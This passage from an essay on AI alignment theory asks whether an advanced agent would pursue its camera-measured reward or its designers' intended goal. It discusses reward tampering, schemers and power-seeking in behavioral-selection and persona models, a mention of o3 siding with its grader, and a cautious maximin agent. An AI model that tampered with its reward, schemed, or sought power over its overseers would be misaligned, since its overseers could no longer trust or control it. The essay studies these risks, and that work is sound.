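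The method therefore predicts the direction of a bias, which depends on the training, but not its size in bits. It also gives no single answer if the Assistant isn't one character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a view in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain. An Assistant formed this way might care about the box in some situations and the camera in others.

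It also doesn't apply to an agent with no pretraining, such as a chess program that starts from random weights. Even for language models, Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the behaviour comes from the Assistant. The model might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, or it might be an alien agent that only acts the part. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task it preferred and one it dispreferred. It gave the outcome that led to the preferred task a probability of 88 percent and the other 1 percent, while the pretrained model beneath it usually gave each about half. The model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so some preferences seem to affect more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the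 matter. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, adds the worry that longer and more intensive post-training may make systems less like personas.

### What the system learned first

Researchers can also try to predict a bias from the order in which a model learns things during training. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse abilities that a model already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Patterns found in a pretrained model's internal activity usually carry over to the post-trained version, which supports this expectation. The evidence on how much post-training adds to a model's abilities is mixed. Guo and co-authors found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but Donoway and co-authors found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed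 to acquire new abilities.

For the box and the camera, the prediction depends on which concepts the agent starts with. An agent trained from scratch on camera images may learn a rule about the digits in the picture before it has any concept of a box. That rule already earns full reward, so training gives the agent no reason to replace it after it learns what a box is. The order of learning then favours the proximal model. A pretrained language model has concepts of boxes, cameras and people's intentions before it earns its first reward. If the engineers describe the task in words as improving the world, the model can attach its goal to that idea from the start, which favours the distal model.

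Training puts no pressure on either model while both earn the same reward, but small differences between what people intended and what the reward measured could still gradually weaken the early goal. The version of o3 that grew more inclined to side with the grader during training suggests this could happen. To predict how far the goal would weaken, researchers would have to test saved versions of a system from many stages of training. The order in which an agent learns concepts is also of little help when it learned both in pretraining and nobody knows which was easier to attach to the reward.

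### Selection by behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris combined several of these ideas in their behavioral selection model of December 2025. They call a piece of computation inside an AI system that influences its actions a cognitive pattern, and they follow it through these steps:

1. The pattern leads the system to act in certain ways during training.
2. The actions have consequences, such as high reward.
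3. Because of those consequences, training strengthens or weakens the pattern.
4. The strengthened patterns influence what the system does in deployment, when people put it to use.

To predict a system's motives, we look for the motives that, through the actions they cause in training, do most to secure their own influence in deployment. At least three types of system have such motives. Fitness-seekers want that influence for its own sake, or want something causally close to it, such as reward. Schemers want it as a means to long-term power. Kludges have a collection of narrower aims that happen to suit the training tasks, such as pleasing the user and hard-coding the answers to tests.

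At their best, all three behave identically in training, so selection by behaviour can't distinguish between them. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add implicit priors, which make some patterns more likely than others before selection acts. A preference for simplicity is one of these priors, so a reader who rejects the razor can drop that prior and keep the rest of the model.

An agent that pursues the camera's reading is a fitness-seeker, because the reading is one step from the reward, while an agent that pursues the number on the box aims at something further back in the chain. The two do equally well until something comes between the box and the camera. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent could earn more by attending to the camera in one training episode out of every thousand, and that each such episode increases the camera pattern's influence by 1 percent relative to the box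 pattern's. A million episodes include a thousand of these, and 1.01 to the thousandth power is about 21,000, or 14 bits. That would overcome a prior of 10 bits in favour of the box, but a prior of 20 bits would survive until about 1,400 such episodes.

The model therefore predicts a drift towards the proximal model whenever the reward can be fooled during training. If the reward is never fooled, the prediction depends on the priors.

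The third type, kludges, also matters for Cohen's conclusion. According to a 2026 clarification of the model, people who see a system exploit flaws in its reward too rarely ask what motivates it. A competent reward-seeker would find creative ways to get reward as it became more powerful, but a kludge tuned to the training tasks would be unlikely to competently pursue a highly unprecedented strategy, such as taking over the world. Such a kludge would have adopted neither the distal model nor the proximal one in Cohen's sense, because it wouldn't be acting on any general account of where reward comes from.

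A serious objection is that the model leaves out reflection. A system that deliberates about its own motives may change them, and the clarification accepts that this might be the dominant cause of what AI systems end up wanting. Human motives suggest how far the model's predictions could be off. People differ in how much they seek status, take risks or want children, although selection favoured all of these motives in at least some of their ancestors. Culture has since shaped human motives a great deal, and AI systems with better memory and more contact with one another might go through something similar in deployment. An agent that had learned to pursue the camera might reflect that its designers had meant the box. It might then adopt their goal or decide that their intentions were irrelevant, and the selection steps don't determine which.

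### One support among several

None of these methods gives a firm answer for an agent as advanced as Cohen's, but each offers some way to assess the third assumption without the predictive razor. This is possible because the assumption is local, meaning that it concerns a single comparison. Every step of an argument may rely on a global assumption, so a reader who rejects one has to give up the whole argument. The razor is nearly global in Christiano's argument about simulated beings.

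Suppose a reader gives the predictive razor a probability of 0.6. If the razor is true, the reader thinks the third assumption has a 90 percent chance of holding for some agent. If it is false, the other methods still leave a 50 percent chance. Then

P(premise) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74.

If the premise could be true only if the razor holds, the second term would be zero and the answer would be 0.54. The gap widens as confidence in the razor falls. If the razor has a probability of 0.2, the premise has a probability of 0.58 with the second term and 0.18 without it. Someone who rejects the razor completely gives the premise 0.5 with the second term and zero without it.

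A strong simplicity bias could also lead an agent to dismiss the proximal model, so rejecting the razor can make the premise more likely. Someone who gives the premise a probability of 0.6 if the razor holds and 0.8 if it doesn't should become more worried on hearing that learners have no such bias.

If the other five assumptions, and the steps that connect them to Cohen's conclusion, have a joint probability of 0.5 given the third, the conclusion has a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.27. So a critic who refutes the razor weakens the argument somewhat, but still has to argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would be overwhelmingly biased towards the box.

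### Hidden uses of the razor

The calculation assumes that the razor supports only one step. If it also supports others that don't mention it, rejecting it does far more harm. Suppose three steps each have a 90 percent chance with the razor and a 50 percent chance without it, and are otherwise independent. The chance that all three hold is

0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.49,

and for someone who rejects the razor it is only 0.125. (Multiplying 0.74 by itself three times gives 0.41, which is too low because the three steps tend to stand or fall together.)

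A sceptic might find a hidden use of the razor just after the agent's experiment with the sheet of paper. Cohen expects the agent to adopt something like the proximal model. But the result also fits the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees until the agent seizes power, and zero from then on. An agent that took this hypothesis seriously would have a strong reason not to seize power. If Cohen sets this hypothesis aside only because it is longer, the argument relies on the razor at a second step.

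The best reply is that an agent can set the hypothesis aside because it understands the equipment. An engineer who has read the software knows, without comparing the lengths of two programs, that it will process a picture in the same way whoever controls the building. Cohen's first assumption is already that the agent can form hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people do. The step then doesn't need the razor, but it still depends on an inductive bias, namely that the agent will extend what it has learned to unprecedented situations roughly as an engineer would.

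Alternatives to the razor can also rely on simplicity. Marks and colleagues argue that training will probably reuse a model's characters because they provide "a simple way to fit the post-training data". A reader who rejected the razor and used this argument instead would still be relying on simplicity. They could instead use the direct evidence that the same internal patterns appear before and after post-training, which doesn't depend on why training reuses them. This reliance is easier to spot in the behavioral selection model, which explicitly includes simplicity among its priors.

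### A premise that is hard to pin down

If people may support a premise by any method, they can keep switching methods. When a critic shows that simplicity gives no reason to believe the third assumption, a defender can argue from personas, and then from the order of training. The premise might never face a decisive test. A defender who runs out of methods might fall back on a probability of 0.5 because nobody knows, but a defender would need as much evidence for 0.5 as for 0.9. Choosing 0.5 out of ignorance would apply the principle of indifference, which gave contradictory answers about random chords and about goals.

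Part of the reply is that the premise has definite content, even though its supporters may disagree about method: it is false for an agent that considers the proximal model too improbable to be worth testing. Engineers could look for an agent that readily gives up a millionth of what it might gain to test other hypotheses, but refuses to give up that much to find out whether the camera matters. If the agent understood the test and faced no special risk in taking it, its refusal would suggest a bias of at least 20 bits. This would count against the premise for that kind of agent, whatever method had been used to support it. Defenders of the premise could make it easier to refute by stating beforehand which results would change their minds.

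The agents that engineers can test still differ from the ones Cohen describes. But if a defender of the premise answers every negative result by saying that the agent wasn't advanced enough, the premise becomes untestable, just as the razor does if whatever a learner does counts as "simple". The defender would need to specify which ability the agent lacked and explain why that ability should weaken the bias.

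People who are free to choose their method may also be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they want. Someone alarmed by AI could cite selection by behaviour, which tends to favour the camera, and someone who isn't could cite all the people in human writing who care about more than measurements. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes researchers who choose assumptions to generate a predetermined conclusion as "conflating science and advocacy". He calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes".

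Allowing only the razor wouldn't solve this, because people could still choose the programming language or the measure of simplicity to suit themselves. It would help more if readers committed to a method before seeing what it implied, or applied every method they considered reasonable and reported all the results.

### Reporting a range

Manski generally advises against choosing a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence. He quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who held that the choice among such hypotheses "must to some extent be arbitrary" and suggested simplicity as one guide. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why scientists must choose one, since they could instead make predictions under every plausible hypothesis. If the purpose is to make good decisions, a defender of simplicity would also have to show that choosing the simplest hypothesis improves those decisions.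 As far as Manski knows, philosophers of science haven't addressed this.

The alternative is partial identification, which means working out the set of answers that the data and some credible assumptions allow. Dominitz and Manski illustrate it with missing data. Let y be an outcome between 0 and 1, and let z be 1 for people whose outcome a survey observes and 0 for the rest. The average is

E(y) = E(y | z = 1) P(z = 1) + E(y | z = 0) P(z = 0).

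A large enough survey reveals everything on the right except E(y | z = 0), the average among people who didn't answer. Without further assumptions, that average could be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible values of E(y) form an interval as wide as the share of people who didn't answer.

In the US labour force survey mentioned earlier, 67.1 percent of households responded. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the people in those households were unemployed, and treat the response rate as if it applied to people. The unemployment rate for everyone could then be anywhere from 3.4 to 36.3 percent. Analysts often assume that people who didn't respond had the same unemployment rate as those who did, which gives exactly 5 percent. Dominitz and Manski remark that the simplicity of this assumption gives it surface appeal under Occam's razor, although it is seldom credible for surveys. A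 weaker assumption, that between 3 and 15 percent of the people who didn't respond were unemployed, gives a range of 4.3 to 8.3 percent.

The calculation for the third assumption has the same form. The case in which the razor is true corresponds to the people who answered, and the case in which it is false corresponds to those who didn't. If a reader has no idea how likely the premise is if the razor is false, its probability could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94. The width of this range, 0.4, is the chance that the razor is false. If all the methods the reader considers reasonable give the premise a probability between 0.3 and 0.8 when the razor is false, the range narrows to between 0.66 and 0.86. Two readers who prefer different methods could both accept this range, and neither could change it by citing only their preferred method.

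An inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Dominitz and Manski suggest starting with minimal assumptions and strengthening them step by step, or starting with strong ones and weakening them, to see how much each assumption contributes. Cohen's third assumption does well by this standard because it requires only an upper limit on the bias. People who disagree about simplicity can agree on an upper limit more easily than on an exact value.

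Critics object that ranges can be too wide. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a cautious way to treat missing survey answers that assumed nothing about them, but Cochran later judged the resulting limits on error too wide to be useful. Someone who allowed for every conceivable bias would get a range of 0 to 1 for nearly every claim about advanced AI. Dominitz and Manski call it nihilism when a decision maker ignores credible information in this way, though they concede that people disagree about what is credible. When people complain about wide ranges, Manski replies that researchers should accept that they can't draw conclusions as strong as they would like.

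His advice concerns what people should believe about a learner and doesn't predict what the learner will do. An agent trained with the box and the camera may settle on one of the two models even if nobody outside can tell which.

### An agent that keeps several models

Engineers could also try to build the advice into the agent. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen describes the agent he designed to violate the assumption about rational planning. It keeps a set of plausible models that predict its past observations fairly well. For each course of action, it assumes that the model predicting the lowest reward is true. It then takes the course of action with the best worst case, a rule decision theorists call maximin.

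Suppose the agent can do its work honestly or cover the box for good, with these rewards:

| | Distal model true | Proximal model true | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cover the box | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximised its expected reward would cover the box if it gave the proximal model a probability above 62.5 percent. A maximin agent would do the work however probable the proximal model was, as long as the distal model stayed in the set.

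Manski often prefers minimax regret. An action's regret is how far it falls short of the best available action, and this rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the table it also favours honest work. But if the work earned only 0.5, its largest regret would rise to 0.5 and the largest regret from covering the box would fall to 0.3, so an agent following this rule would cover the box. Keeping a range of models therefore doesn't make an agent safe unless its rule for acting on that range is cautious in the right way.

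Cohen's agent would be useless if it never tried anything new, so it asks a human mentor to act for it whenever every option looks bad. It learns which actions are safe by watching the mentor, and in time it should earn at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen expects it to do better than people eventually, because it can generalise from the mentor's actions.

This protection works only while some model in the set predicts that tampering ends badly. A few smudges on the lens could give the agent strong evidence against the distal model. If the agent dropped that model and no other predicted a bad outcome, the worst-case reward for covering the box would rise from 0.2 to 1. Leike and Hutter's world that punishes any departure from a fixed policy could replace the distal model. It made their agent dogmatic, but here it would keep the agent from covering the box. Cohen's solution is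 to make the agent pessimistic enough to keep a wide variety of models, so that for any radically new course of action at least one of them predicts a low reward.
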